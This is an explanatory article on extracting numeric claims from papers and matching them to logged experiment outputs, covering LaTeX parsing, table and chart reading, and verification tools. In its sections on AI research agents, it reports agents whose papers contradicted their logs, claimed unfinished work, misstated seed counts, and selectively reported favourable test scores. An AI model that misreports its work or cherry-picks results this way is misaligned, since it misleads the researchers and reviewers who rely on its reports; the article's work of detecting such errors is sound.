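# Extracting numeric claims from manuscripts and matching them to logged experiment outputs

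## What does it mean to check a paper's number against its experiment log?

Papers in machine learning and the computational sciences report results as numbers, such as an accuracy, an error or a simulated energy. A program produced each number, or the values it was calculated from, and usually saved them to a file. Checking a paper's number against its experiment log means finding the value or values in those files that the number came from, and seeing whether they belong to the experiment the paper describes.

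A number in a paper can differ from the one in the log because someone rounded it, averaged it with others, copied from the neighbouring row or typed it from memory. Readers of an ordinary journal article cannot tell, because they don't have the files. Much of the recent work on the problem therefore concerns AI research agents, programs built on a large language model that run experiments and write papers about them with little human help. Their files are easier to obtain, and their papers have given people reason to check the numbers.

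### What an experiment leaves behind

Suppose a team wants a program that sorts product reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. The team trains a model on a dataset of reviews that people have already labelled. The model is a program with many adjustable internal numbers, and training changes them gradually until the model's answers fit the labels. Testing the model on the same reviews would overstate how well it handles new ones, so the team divides the dataset into three splits. It trains the model on the training split, uses the validation split to choose between versions of the model, and keeps the test split until the end to produce the score reported in the paper. The splits in this example are the same sizes as those used by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, a study of flaws in automated research systems, which had one dataset divided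 into 20,000 training, 5,000 validation and 10,000 test examples.

A metric is a rule that turns the model's answers into a score. The simplest is accuracy, the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of predictions. In the example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, 40 correct answers out of 50 give 80%. Readers need to know both the metric and the data split to interpret a score. The same model might reach an accuracy of 0.93 on the training split, 0.85 on validation and 0.84 on test, and one file may list all three within a few lines of each other.

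Training also involves chance. The model's internal numbers usually start from random values, and the program shuffles the examples. A seed is the whole number that starts the random number generator, and reusing it repeats the same random choices. A different seed gives a slightly different model with a slightly different score. Researchers often train with several seeds and report the average score.

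A run is one execution of an experiment with a fixed configuration and seed. MLflow, a tool for logging experiments, uses nearly the same definition: an execution of some piece of code, such as a single call of a training script. But if the script loops over three seeds, MLflow may record one run where a checker needs three. The configuration consists of settings, which are numbers people choose rather than measure. One example is the learning rate, which controls how much the model's internal numbers change at each training step. In a paper, a setting looks just like a result, so 0.1 could be a learning rate or an error rate.

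During training, the program may save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's internal numbers at a particular moment, so that the team can return to the version that did best on validation. Each checkpoint has its own scores. The program also prints a log, perhaps with the validation accuracy after every pass through the training data, and often writes the final scores to a tidier file at the end, in a format such as JSON (nested names and values) or CSV (a plain table). All these machine-written outputs, including logs, count as result files here. Microsoft's *View training results with MLflow runs* shows their typical content as key-value pairs, each a name with a number attached. A number like 0.8398 is hard to check without its name, but `test_accuracy: 0.8398` in a folder called `baseline/seed_1` is almost certainly the baseline's test accuracy for seed 1.

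### A claim and an entry, side by side

The team compares a baseline, the existing method that it hopes to beat, with a new method. It trains each with three seeds and gets these accuracies on the test split:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.8398 | 0.8361 | 0.8459 | 0.8406 |
| New method | 0.8612 | 0.8587 | 0.8703 | 0.8634 |

There are six runs and six result files, and no file contains a mean. The paper reports 84.1 for the baseline, 86.3 for the new method, and "a gain of 2.2 points".

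Each of these is a numeric claim, a number that reports a result together with what the paper says it measures. Its counterpart is an evidence entry, one number in a result file together with the text that identifies it. Here is the 84.1 as a record, next to one of the entries behind it:

| Field | Numeric claim | Evidence entry |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 84.1 | 0.8398 |
| Decimals | 1 | 4 |
| Unit | percent | fraction of 1, unstated |
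| Method | baseline | `baseline`, from the folder name |
| Dataset | product reviews | `reviews`, from the configuration |
| Split | test | `test`, from the key |
| Metric | accuracy | `accuracy`, from the key |
| Statistic | mean over three seeds | single value, seed 1 |

The records differ in value, unit and statistic, even though the log entry is one of the sources of the claim. The other rows connect them. On the paper's side, those rows are filled in from the context around the number, which is the sentence it appears in or, for a table, the row label, column header and caption. Careless writing leaves gaps in this context. If 84.1 is an average over seeds but isn't described as one, the statistic field stays empty and the checker has to try different possibilities.

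Working checkers use less information than this. The one in *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) stores four things about a claim: its value, its number of decimals, whether it is a percentage, and the set of words around it. For a log entry, it stores the value, the words in the key, log line and file path, and a flag for numbers that come from bulk data. It has no separate field for the method or the split. Those details are mixed in with the other words, and the program counts shared words without interpreting them. This can work well. In one paper it checked, a sentence gave a half-chain entropy (a quantity from quantum physics) of 0.8749 bits, and an output file contained 0.87487 under the key `half_chain_entropy_bits`. The logged value rounds to the printed one, and the words in the key also appear in the sentence.

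### From the number to a verdict

A full check takes six steps. The checker first extracts the paper's claims, meaning the numbers that report results, and leaves out settings, dates and the like. It then indexes the result files, so that every number in them becomes an evidence entry that a program can look up by value. Next, it compares the claims with these entries. The 84.1 would match any logged value between 0.8405 and 0.8415, but none of the three baseline scores is in that range. The 86.3 would match a score between 0.8625 and 0.8635, but the new method has no score in that range.

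A checker that stopped at this point would report two correct numbers as missing, so it also has to reconstruct printed numbers by calculating them from several logged ones. The mean of the baseline scores is 0.8406, which prints as 84.1, and the mean of the other three is 0.8634, which prints as 86.3. The unrounded means differ by 2.28 points, which rounds to 2.3, but the printed gain is 2.2. Subtracting 84.1 from 86.3 gives 2.2, so the writer probably rounded the means before subtracting.

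Next the checker links the claim to the specific runs, metric and split that produced it. A matching value is not enough to establish this link. If an unrelated run had a validation accuracy of 0.8409, it would also round to 84.1, and only the context would give a reason to prefer the three test scores. Papers also sometimes present a real logged value as the result of a different experiment, metric, split or statistic. This error, called misattribution, accounts for most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in their sample.

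The last step is to give each claim a verdict, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues use three. A claim is "certified" if its value occurs in a result file and the context identifies the source better than chance would explain, "unattributed" if the value occurs but no source stands out, and "untraced" if no result file contains the value at the printed precision. Their checker has no reconstruction step, so with only the six files above to search, it would label the 84.1 untraced even though the number is right. If the team's script had also saved the mean, the claim could have been certified.

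### Neighbouring checks

Some older tools use only the paper, checking whether its numbers are consistent with each other. Statcheck recomputes p-values from the test statistics printed beside them, and GRIM flags averages that are arithmetically impossible for the stated sample size. Such a check would not flag the 2.2-point gain, since 86.3 minus 84.1 is 2.2.

Rerunning the experiment takes much more work and answers a different question, which is whether the procedure gives a similar result a second time. New seeds will normally give different numbers, and the baseline's scores already span almost a full point, from 0.8361 to 0.8459. A second run that scored 0.842 would be reassuring about the method, but it wouldn't show whether the team had copied its own results correctly.

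Checking a number against the log can show where it came from, but not whether the experiment was sound. If a bug in the scoring code puts a wrong score into the file and the writer copies it faithfully, the file and the paper agree. Selective reporting is even harder to spot. Luo and colleagues examined two open-source systems that carry out research automatically and found that both used test-split scores to help decide which experiments to report, favouring strong test results even where training or validation results were weak. Every number in such a paper could match its logged run, and the paper would still make the method look better than it is.

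A manuscript can also contain numbers that shouldn't be expected in the log, such as results taken from other papers. *Paper Pilot* (2026), a design for a system that drafts manuscripts under human supervision, separates literature evidence, which supports statements about earlier work, from artifact evidence, which supports the manuscript's own computations. If the team had taken its 84.1 from another article, it would need to cite that article. The 86.3 needs artifact evidence because the team measured it.

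### Papers that come with their files

Luo and colleagues had a language model audit automatically produced research for flaws such as selective reporting and misuse of metrics. The model classified 51% of cases correctly when given only the final paper, which is about chance level, and 74% when also given the logs and code. It improved because the papers left out much of what happened during the research, and the same reason applies to claim checking. The percentages themselves do not carry over, because these were flaws of method rather than miscopied numbers.

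Most of the evidence on claim-level checking comes from a single collection of AI-written papers, published in October 2026. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents write a follow-up to each of fifteen scientific papers, in fields that include quantum computing, plasma physics and computational chemistry. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, proposed the follow-ups as extensions of their own work that they believed nobody had published. The agents had no time limit and were told in advance that numbers in the paper must trace to an entry in the logs. They submitted 135 papers, each with its code and logs.

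Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check. OpenAI's language model GPT-6-Astra judged every submission four times against a list of specific questions. A paper could fail in more than one way. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 reported work that the agent had not completed. The 21 papers that passed came from only three agents: GPT-6-Astra with 11, GPT-5.6-Sol with 6 and Claude-Opus-5.5 with 4.

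The figure of 114 depends on the pass mark and the judge. A paper failed if it fell short on a single question; with a pass mark of 90% of the questions, 31 papers would have passed instead of 21. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different model grade 30 of the submissions, it passed 12 of them, while the original judge passed 6. A verdict on a whole paper also does not show whether one of its numbers is wrong or fifty.

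A reader has to check the numbers one at a time, and the benchmark's release makes this possible. It contains each agent's working directory as the judge saw it, with the code, configuration files, logs and every result file the agent wrote. A search can therefore cover the whole surviving record rather than only what an author chose to publish. The release also includes the papers in LaTeX, the typesetting source behind the PDF, from which a program can extract numbers, table headers and captions far more reliably than from the PDF itself. File names help too. One agent, working on a method for choosing measurements in automated experiments, saved its results under names such as `nondiff__grid__seed0.json`, which give the test function, the method and the seed. Lee and colleagues reproduce a listing of that folder with ten seeds for most methods and one for the baseline called "grid", followed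 by the agent's statement that every main method had ten. Anyone can catch this error by counting the files, without running any code. It did little harm, since the grid method involves no randomness and would have given the same result ten times.

Even a complete copy of the directory may lack records that the agent should have saved. Lee and colleagues found required files or records missing or inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions, including training logs for individual seeds. A number cannot be traced if its log was never saved, even if it was reported honestly.

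Even so, reading the record takes far fewer resources than repeating the work. The agents spent about 1,943 hours producing the submissions, some of them on machines with eight high-end graphics processors, and the grading took 63 hours. But the grading checked few individual numbers. The judge's list averaged two or three questions per paper about whether numbers could be traced, whereas Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker extracted 14,577 claims with at least two significant digits from 99 of the submissions, or roughly 147 per paper.

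## How are numeric claims found in a paper's text?

Most numbers in a research paper are something other than its own results, such as section numbers, citation years, learning rates, subscripts in equations, and scores quoted from other work. The extractor, the part of a checker that reads the paper, has to pick out the numbers that report the paper's own results and keep enough of the surrounding text to show what each one measures. If the extractor mistakes a learning rate for a result, the checker will search for a measurement that doesn't exist, and any result the extractor misses will go unchecked.

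### From LaTeX source to a list of numbers

Suppose the team with the review classifier has a file called `results.tex` that contains this passage (an epoch is one pass through the training data):

```
With a learning rate of 0.001 and three seeds, the new method
reaches \newacc\% accuracy on the test split after 12 epochs,
against \baseacc\% for the baseline. An earlier system
reached 85.2\% \citep{smith2019}.
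```

The two most important numbers in the passage appear only as `\newacc` and `\baseacc`, which are macros, or abbreviations, that the team has defined elsewhere as 86.3 and 84.1. The passage may also be missing from the paper's main file, which might just contain the command `\input{results}`. The checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built therefore starts by replacing each `\input` and `\include` command with the contents of the file it points to, and each numeric macro with its value. Without this step, it would miss results in particular, because AI agents often insert computed values through macros. One agent in the *Into the Unknown* benchmark kept such values in a file called `numbers.tex` and wrote a script to compare them with the logs of a repeated run.

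Next, the checker removes the bibliography, which contains many years and page numbers. An extractor should also drop comments, since authors sometimes leave old results in them. In LaTeX, a percent sign starts a comment unless it is escaped as `\%`, which prints a percent sign.

The checker then searches the remaining text for numbers with a decimal point, a percent sign or a scientific exponent, and ignores other whole numbers. It also sets aside values with only one significant digit. Leading zeros don't count as significant, so 0.001 has one significant digit, while 0.1000 has four. In the example, this gives:

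| Number | What the rules do | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | set aside, one significant digit | setting |
| three | not found, written as a word | number of runs |
| 86.3% | keep | result |
| 12 | ignore, whole number | setting |
| 84.1% | keep | result |
| 85.2% | keep | another paper's result |
| 2019 | ignore, whole number | citation year |

For each number it keeps, the checker fills in the record described earlier and adds the count of significant digits. An extractor has to count decimals in the printed text, because converting 86.30 to a floating-point number first would drop the final zero and lose the fact that the paper reported two decimals. For context, the checker takes the surrounding 160 characters, or the labels and caption if the number is in a table.

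### When only a PDF exists

A PDF has the macros expanded and the comments removed, which saves some work. But it mainly stores characters and their positions on the page, so a program has to rebuild the sentences from those. Extraction often garbles superscripts. For example, 10⁻³ may become "10-3", and 84.1 followed by a superscript citation number 12 may become "84.112".

Converted text can also be inconsistent or incomplete. *AppliedScientist* (2026), which describes a system for revising papers with AI reviews, has a language model check the numbers in a review against the converted paper. According to the model's instructions, a number may appear as plain text, LaTeX mathematics or a cell in an HTML table, and the conversion may omit a table or figure. The model may therefore mark a number as wrong only if the text contradicts it. There is no penalty for a number it can't find.

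Language models can also read the PDF directly. *ORCHID* (2026), a project that collects thermodynamic data from materials science papers, tested several PDF readers on synthetic papers with known values. The AI readers recovered one kind of table almost completely from computer-generated PDFs and largely from degraded scans, while conventional tools recovered far fewer rows even from the clean PDFs. Real papers can be harder, for instance when the hidden text layer that a program reads is corrupted even though the page looks fine.

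### Telling results from settings

Simple patterns often fail to identify numeric claims, because whether a number is a claim depends more on its meaning than its format. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra et al., 2026) describes an automated research system that attaches a log line to every sentence containing a number. A verifier extracts the number from the sentence and compares it with the log line. In 15 papers it extracted 639 claims, of which 12 failed. The researchers checked the failures by hand and found at most two to four real mismatches. Most of the failures were extraction errors. The verifier had treated "80GB GPU", a hardware description, as an experimental result, and had turned the subscript in *S*ₖ₋₁ into the number −1.0. It had also picked up settings from the methods sections.

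These errors were found because the numbers didn't match. A setting that happened to match its log line would have been counted as a verified result, so there may be more extraction errors than were found.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues' human labels give a better estimate of how many extracted numbers are real claims. Annotators marked 45 of the 256 extracted numbers as "not a claim", meaning either a setting or an extraction error, so about 82% were real claims. The sample contained extra claims that the checker had certified, so the share across whole papers could be different. Nobody measured how many results the extractor missed.

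The annotators counted grid values, tolerances, thresholds, confidence levels and other chosen parameters as settings, along with anything calculated by hand from settings. Even with written rules, one annotator at first labelled a grid spacing as a traceable result. The label depends on how the paper presents the number. One paper gave 0.1000 as an encoder's result, but the closest match in the files was a configuration value. The annotators treated this as a real claim with the wrong source because the sentence presented the number as a result.

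An extractor can use a number's location as a clue to whether it is a result. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a research system that rejects its own draft if unverified numbers appear in "strict" sections, which include the abstract, experiments and results. Limiting extraction to these sections would have avoided the settings that Meng and colleagues' verifier took from methods sections. But results sections contain settings too. For example, the sentence about half-chain entropy from the previous section contains "0.8749 bits at 4.0", where 4.0 appears to be the condition under which the entropy was measured.

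Numbers from other papers usually have a citation nearby, as the 85.2% does in the example. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' rules don't use this clue, and some of the six claims that their annotators couldn't find in the files were values quoted from earlier literature. But a number near a citation can still come from the team's own runs. If the team wrote "the baseline (Smith, 2019) reaches 84.1%", the citation would be for the method, not the number. Flagging such numbers as possibly borrowed is therefore safer than deleting them.

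### Whole numbers and single digits

Ignoring whole numbers removes most counts, indices and years. Ignoring one-digit values also helps, because a reported 0.1 would match so many unrelated log entries that a match would be almost uninformative.

A search for decimals and percent signs misses some false statements. The benchmark's official judge found a paper that claimed 400 training epochs where the logs showed 320, and another that claimed ten seeds where the agent had run nine. The checker would have ignored both claims. An epoch count is normally a setting, but "we trained for 400 epochs" also describes what happened, and a log can contradict it. Some results are whole numbers too. The search would miss Meng and colleagues' main finding, that the scores in 12 out of 12 papers could be reproduced.

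A script can keep whole numbers and remove only the irrelevant ones. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026), an experiment on turning written theories into code, includes such a script in its published materials. The script removes column counts, font sizes, cross-reference targets and the years inside citation keys, then checks that every remaining number in the LaTeX appears, character for character, in a verified source document. This is practical because the script searches a document that people have already checked, whereas a 12 would match almost anywhere in a large folder of logs.

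A narrower rule seems more promising for matching claims to logs. The extractor could keep a whole number when the next word is "epochs", "seeds", "samples" or another name for something a program can count in the log files. These claims would need a separate check, since a log of 320 epochs may never list 320 among its results.

### Words, ranges and crowded sentences

Authors don't always write a result as a single exact number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' own paper has plenty of examples:

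| Wording in the paper | Underlying result | What a search for decimals and percent signs finds |
|---|---|---|
| "over 90% precision" | 78 of 85, or 92% | 90% |
| "87–95%" | 87% in one sample, 95% in another | 95% only |
| "about a third" | 0.34 and 0.39 | nothing |
| "twice as many" | 12 against 6 | nothing |

A checker that treated "over 90%" as exactly 90% would wrongly reject a result of 92%, so the extractor needs to record the word "over" and pass the claim on as a lower limit. For a range, the extractor needs to record two values, each with its own source, and apply the percent sign to both. "About a third" can become 0.33 with a wide margin, while "doubles" and "twice as many" become a ratio of 2 between two results that the extractor must also identify.

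Several numbers in one sentence cause a different problem. In the example passage, 86.3 and 84.1 are so close together that their 160-character contexts are nearly the same. Both contexts contain "new method" and "baseline", so a program that only counts shared words can't match each number to its method. In part of their sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues looked at 37 traceable claims that the checker had failed to certify. In 13 of them, the checker had found the right log entry but the context score was slightly too low, typically because the sentence reported several numbers. Cutting the context at the nearest comma or conjunction would help with "against 84.1% for the baseline", but not with "86.3 and 84.1, respectively", where the extractor has to pair two lists.

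### Trained extractors

Researchers have worked on finding quantities in scientific text for years, mostly to collect measurements from the literature. They mark the quantities in example texts and train a model to find them in new ones, rather than writing rules. *Wiki-Quantities and Wiki-Measurements* (Göpfert, Kuckertz and colleagues, 2025) reviews the available datasets of marked examples. The dataset behind the tool grobid-quantities has only 35 documents, but it covers lists, ranges, upper and lower limits, and numbers written as words. MeasEval, a dataset from a 2021 competition, has 428 paragraphs. *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (2026) explains that an extractor has to find the measured entity, the measured property and any qualifiers, as well as the quantity and its unit. For the 84.1, the entity would roughly be the baseline, the property would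 be its accuracy, and the qualifier would be that the team measured it on the test split.

Göpfert and colleagues built a much larger dataset of over 1.2 million quantities from Wikipedia, using the unit-conversion templates in its articles. They also added citations and figure references such as "[1]" and "Table A1" to the ends of sentences, so that a model trained on the dataset would learn not to mistake these for quantities.

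In *MeasHalu*, Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model for the MeasEval task and penalised it for mistakes such as extracting "Fig. 1". They compared it with the 2021 winner, LIORI, and with two general-purpose language models given only instructions. The F1 scores below combine precision (the share of extracted items that are right) and recall (the share of marked items that the extractor finds) into a number between 0 and 1. "Modifier" covers labels such as range or approximation.

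| Extractor | Quantity | Modifier | Measured entity | Measured property | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIORI | 0.861 | 0.642 | 0.437 | 0.467 | 0.163 |
| Huang and colleagues' 7B model | 0.848 | 0.607 | 0.455 | 0.442 | 0.170 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.782 | 0.486 | 0.436 | 0.386 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 | 0.724 | 0.500 | 0.397 | 0.355 | 0.138 |

With different instructions, GPT-5 reached 0.804 for quantities but did worse overall. Both general-purpose models date from 2025, and current models may well score higher.

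All four extractors are much better at finding a number than at identifying what it describes. They do worst on qualifiers, which in a machine learning paper would often contain the split or the averaging rule. This is an argument for the cruder method of Alfaqeeh and colleagues, which keeps all the nearby words without committing to an interpretation. MeasEval also doesn't test whether a system can tell results from settings, so even a perfect score would leave that problem unsolved.

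### Language models that check each other

A language model can be told to ignore numbers that describe settings, and it can recognize a numeric claim made in words, such as "doubles". Some checkers use one for the whole extraction step. *FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, uses a coding agent to list numbers from tables and results sections, together with figure labels. Using a model adds the risk that it may misread a number or invent one.

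*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes the extraction process used by Skepthical, an AI reviewer that checks whether a paper's numbers agree with each other. Two models from different companies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, independently read the PDF and list the numerical statements that a program could verify. They assign each statement to one of eleven kinds of check, such as a row total or agreement between the abstract and the body. For each statement, they must copy the number exactly as printed and quote at least eight consecutive words from the passage containing it.

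A short program compares the two lists and keeps a statement only if the quote, the kind of check and the number all match. Statements that only one model found go on a separate, unverified list. For each matched statement, a third model, GPT-4.1, receives the quote and the kind of check and extracts the number from the passage. It isn't given the first two models' answer, so it can't simply copy it. The statement goes forward only if all three models' numbers match.

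A log checker could adopt most of this method with some changes. It has to find every result in the paper, while Skepthical only has to find statements that it can test against other numbers in the same paper. Requiring two models to agree probably removes some real results, so a log checker should also look up the claims on the unverified list. The blind re-reading works best when the quote contains one number. Given "86.3% accuracy on the test split after 12 epochs, against 84.1% for the baseline", the third model would have no basis for choosing which number to report unless it also received a description such as "accuracy of the baseline".

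Zubeldia and colleagues tested Skepthical as a whole and didn't measure the accuracy of its extraction separately. They planted errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers, and Skepthical detected 80.0% of the numerical errors in astrophysics and 91.1% in machine learning. It could have missed the others at any stage. Claude Code, a general coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7 with Skepthical's instructions, detected 91.1% in astrophysics and 86.7% in machine learning. It wrote its own checking scripts and had no separate models to confirm what it had read.

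## How are values read out of tables and figures?

A table cell often contains only a number, so a program has to work out what it means from the labels, caption and footnotes. Charts usually leave out the number too, so the program also has to estimate it from the position of a bar or line.

### From a table cell to a claim

Suppose the team with the review classifier reports its results in a table with this LaTeX source:

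```
\begin{tabular}{lccc}
                         & Validation & \multicolumn{2}{c}{Test}       \\
Method                   & Acc.       & Acc.                    & Loss \\
Earlier system$^\dagger$ & --         & 85.2                    & --   \\
Baseline                 & 84.9       & 84.1 $\pm$ 0.5          & 39.6 \\
New method               & 87.0       & \textbf{86.3} $\pm$ 0.6 & 34.8 \\
\end{tabular}
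\caption{Accuracy (\%) and loss ($\times 10^{-2}$) on product reviews,
averaged over three seeds. $^\dagger$ As reported by Smith (2019).}
```

The `&` signs separate cells, and `\multicolumn{2}` makes "Test" span two columns. Loss, a second metric, measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the correct labels, so lower is better.

To interpret the 39.6, a program starts at the cell and moves left to the row label, "Baseline". It then moves up to "Loss" and up again to "Test", which covers both of the last two columns. The caption adds the dataset, the number of seeds and a multiplier, which turns 39.6 into 0.396. Doing this for every cell gives nine records, all for the product reviews dataset:

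| Printed | Value to look up | Method | Split | Metric | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85.2 | none, cited from Smith (2019) | earlier system | test | accuracy | unstated |
| 84.9 | 0.849 | baseline | validation | accuracy | mean, 3 seeds |
| 84.1 | 0.841 | baseline | test | accuracy | mean, 3 seeds |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | baseline | test | accuracy | spread |
| 39.6 | 0.396 | baseline | test | loss | mean, 3 seeds |
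| 87.0 | 0.870 | new method | validation | accuracy | mean, 3 seeds |
| 86.3 | 0.863 | new method | test | accuracy | mean, 3 seeds |
| 0.6 | 0.006 | new method | test | accuracy | spread |
| 34.8 | 0.348 | new method | test | loss | mean, 3 seeds |

Merged headers are hard to interpret when only the PDF is available. A header such as "Test" appears in the PDF as a word centred above two columns, and a program that assigns it to only one of them leaves the other without a label for its data split. Horn and Keuper (2026), in *Beyond String Matching*, collected 41,090 tables from papers posted to arXiv in December 2025, and a language model classified about 36% of them as having merged cells or nested structures.

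Multipliers can be ambiguous. Most readers would take "loss (×10⁻²)" to mean that a printed 39.6 stands for 0.396, but some authors write "×10²" for the same thing, because they multiplied the logged values by 100 before printing them. A checker can try both readings, though each extra reading increases the chance of a false match with an unrelated log entry.

The cell "84.1 ± 0.5" contains two claims, an average and a spread. Authors use ± for several statistics, so the extractor should record 0.5 only as a spread until the paper or log shows which statistic it is. The extractor can discard bold type, which usually marks the best result in a column. A dagger beside a value such as 85.2 may mark a result taken from other work, so the extractor has to read the footnote before discarding the dagger. Otherwise, it could mistake the value for one of the team's own results.

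### What leaderboard research has found

Most research on extracting results from machine learning tables has aimed to build leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on the same dataset. A leaderboard entry typically records a task, a dataset, a metric and a score. A claim record needs the dataset, metric and score, along with the method, split and statistic, but not the task.

*AxCell* (Kardas, Czapla and colleagues, 2020) extracted such entries from LaTeX source in stages. One classifier picked out the tables that contained results. Another labelled each cell as a dataset, a metric, one of the paper's own models, a model cited from elsewhere, or something else. It used the cell's position, formatting and citations, along with passages of the paper that mentioned the cell's text. The system then collected evidence about each number from its row, column, caption and the rest of the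 paper, and chose the leaderboard that fitted best. Words that fitted many leaderboards counted for less, so "accuracy" was weaker evidence than the name of a particular dataset.

On a set of language-processing papers, this system reached an F1 score of 25.8% for complete entries, compared with 7.5% for an earlier system that worked from PDFs. Labelling the cells was the main bottleneck. By 2025, systems such as the one in *League* (2025) were giving each table to a language model instead, but they still kept only one record per paper.

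A log checker needs every result. Timmer, Bölücü and Wan (2026), in *MetaLead*, went back to 43 papers from which other researchers had recorded 295 best results, and recorded 3,568 results by hand, about 83 per paper. They also noted the training and test datasets separately and labelled each result as a baseline, a proposed method or a variation. They then tested how well language models could extract the same records. These are the F1 scores, in percent, of three of the stronger models:

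| Model | Score alone | Complete record, possible names supplied | Complete record, no names supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.7 | 48.9 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.2 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| o4-mini | 77.8 | 39.4 | 30.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro found 99% of the scores, so its errors were mostly in identifying what those scores described. A record counted as correct only if all six fields matched. Some models wrote "CoNLL-2003 English (test)" where others wrote "CoNLL-2003 English", a difference that might not matter when checking results against logs.

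More recent models copy numbers almost perfectly. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used a small open model to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers. The model first identifies which datasets each table covers, using the captions, the first row and column of each table, and the paper's introduction and experiment section. It then extracts the results for one dataset at a time. To test the copying, Ritzert ran six models on ten papers and compared their values in pairs. Apart from one chemistry dataset where the units caused problems, only 30 of 16,298 comparisons differed by more than rounding.

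The models disagreed more about which rows to include. In one table with 26 methods, three of the six models left out the same nine rows, which had names like "LINKX Minibatch" and looked like minor variations. A leaderboard can reasonably leave out variations, but a log checker has to keep them because they are reported results too.

On ten papers that Ritzert annotated by hand, the extraction had a precision of 99.2% and a recall of 63.9%. Much of the loss in recall came from a cautious filter that rejected results as incompatible with the leaderboard. Removing the filter raised the share of datasets found from 62.1% to 96.1% but lowered precision. A log checker doesn't have to make results from different papers comparable, so it could drop the filter and probably find far more results.

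Baseline rows are a problem for both purposes because a baseline may come from the authors' own runs or from someone else's paper. They made up 1,919 of the 3,568 results that Timmer and colleagues recorded. Labels don't always show where a result came from. In one paper, the authors called a method a baseline in the text but "Ours" in the table. Language models can also confuse the two sources. In *HUGO-CS* (2026), a project that collects data on a metal-coating process, a model extracted two strength values as a paper's own experiments when they summarised another group's work.

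A baseline copied from another paper needs to be checked against that paper, because the same method often has different scores in different papers. Ritzert found that 16.8% of comparable results were significantly worse than a value already published for the same method and dataset.

### Tables in PDFs

If there is no LaTeX source, a program first has to recover the table's rows and columns from the page. Developers often test this on OmniDocBench v1.6, which the *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as the most widely adopted public benchmark for the task. It contains 1,651 PDF pages and scores tables with a measure called TEDS (tree-edit-distance-based similarity). TEDS treats a table as a tree whose branches are rows and whose leaves are cells, and adds up the cost of turning the extracted tree into the correct one:

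TEDS = 1 − d / max(n₁, n₂)

Here *d* is the edit distance between the two trees, and *n₁* and *n₂* are their numbers of nodes. Inserting or deleting a cell adds 1 to *d*, while changing its text adds a fraction that depends on how many characters change.

The best systems score close to 97 out of 100 on the benchmark's overall measure, which averages the scores for text, formulas and tables. OvisOCR2 reached 96.58, and the system in the *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) reached 96.83. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) reports separate table scores for a different benchmark, PureDocBench. In one set of its results, OvisOCR2's TEDS was 95.2 on clean pages, 92.8 on degraded ones and 77.5 in real-world conditions. Another system, TeleOCR, scored 94.0, 86.5 and 75.3. The clean-page scores are the best guide for papers exported directly to PDF.

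An extracted table can get a high TEDS score despite serious errors. Suppose a program reads the team's table perfectly except that it turns 39.6 into 396. The edit distance is 0.25, because one of the four characters is missing. The tree has 25 nodes (the table, its five rows and 19 cells), so the score is 1 − 0.25/25, or 0.99. Horn and Keuper make the same criticism, giving a lost decimal point and a lost minus sign as examples. When people rated 518 extracted tables for accuracy, their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with TEDS and 0.93 with the scores from a language model acting as judge.

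Even that judge may be too lenient for log checking. In Horn and Keuper's example, 85.0% also became 85%, which they treat as harmless, but checking a value against a log requires knowing how many decimals the paper printed. If the PDF has an intact text layer, a program can take the digits from that layer and use the table reader only for the rows and columns.

### Estimating a value from a chart

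Some results appear only in charts. Timmer and colleagues excluded these from their dataset because the values were often ambiguous or too hard to extract. *HUGO-CS* found that many of the experiments its text-based system missed had results only in figures.

To read a chart, a program or person first calibrates the axis by finding two tick marks with known values. If the ticks are at pixels *p₁* and *p₂* and have the values *q₁* and *q₂*, a point at pixel *p* has the value

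q = q₁ + (p − p₁)(q₂ − q₁) / (p₂ − p₁)

which is the formula that Ma, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) use in *LinePilot Digitizer*. Suppose the review team draws its test accuracies as bars, on an axis that runs from 60 to 100 over 400 pixels. Each pixel is then worth 0.1 points. Image software counts pixel rows from the top, so the 60 might be at row 450 and the 100 at row 50. If the top of the baseline's bar is at row 209, its value is 60 + (−241 × 40)/(−400), which is 84.1.

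Placing the top of the bar one pixel too high or low changes the answer by 0.1. Calibration errors add to this. If the program places the 100 tick at row 48 instead of 50, it reads the same bar as 83.98. With both kinds of error, a fair estimate would be 84.1, give or take 0.2. That is easily precise enough to tell the baseline from the new method at 86.3, but not to tell whether the bar represents the baseline's mean over three seeds (84.06) or the score of seed 1 alone (83.98). Halving the image's height would double the value of each pixel and make the estimate worse.

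On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the formula has to use the logarithms of the values. The point halfway between 100 and 1,000 is about 316, whereas a linear formula would give 550. If each factor of ten takes up 100 pixels, an error of one pixel changes the value by 2.3%, and an error of ten pixels changes it by 26%. A checker should therefore express the uncertainty of a reading from these charts as a percentage.

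Comparing bars by height is misleading when the axis is truncated. If the axis starts at 80, a new method scoring 86.3 has a bar 6.3 points tall and a baseline scoring 84.1 has one 4.1 points tall, so the new method looks about 50% better. Calibrating from the tick labels avoids this mistake. Truncation also makes readings more precise, since an axis from 80 to 90 drawn over 400 pixels gives 0.025 points per pixel.

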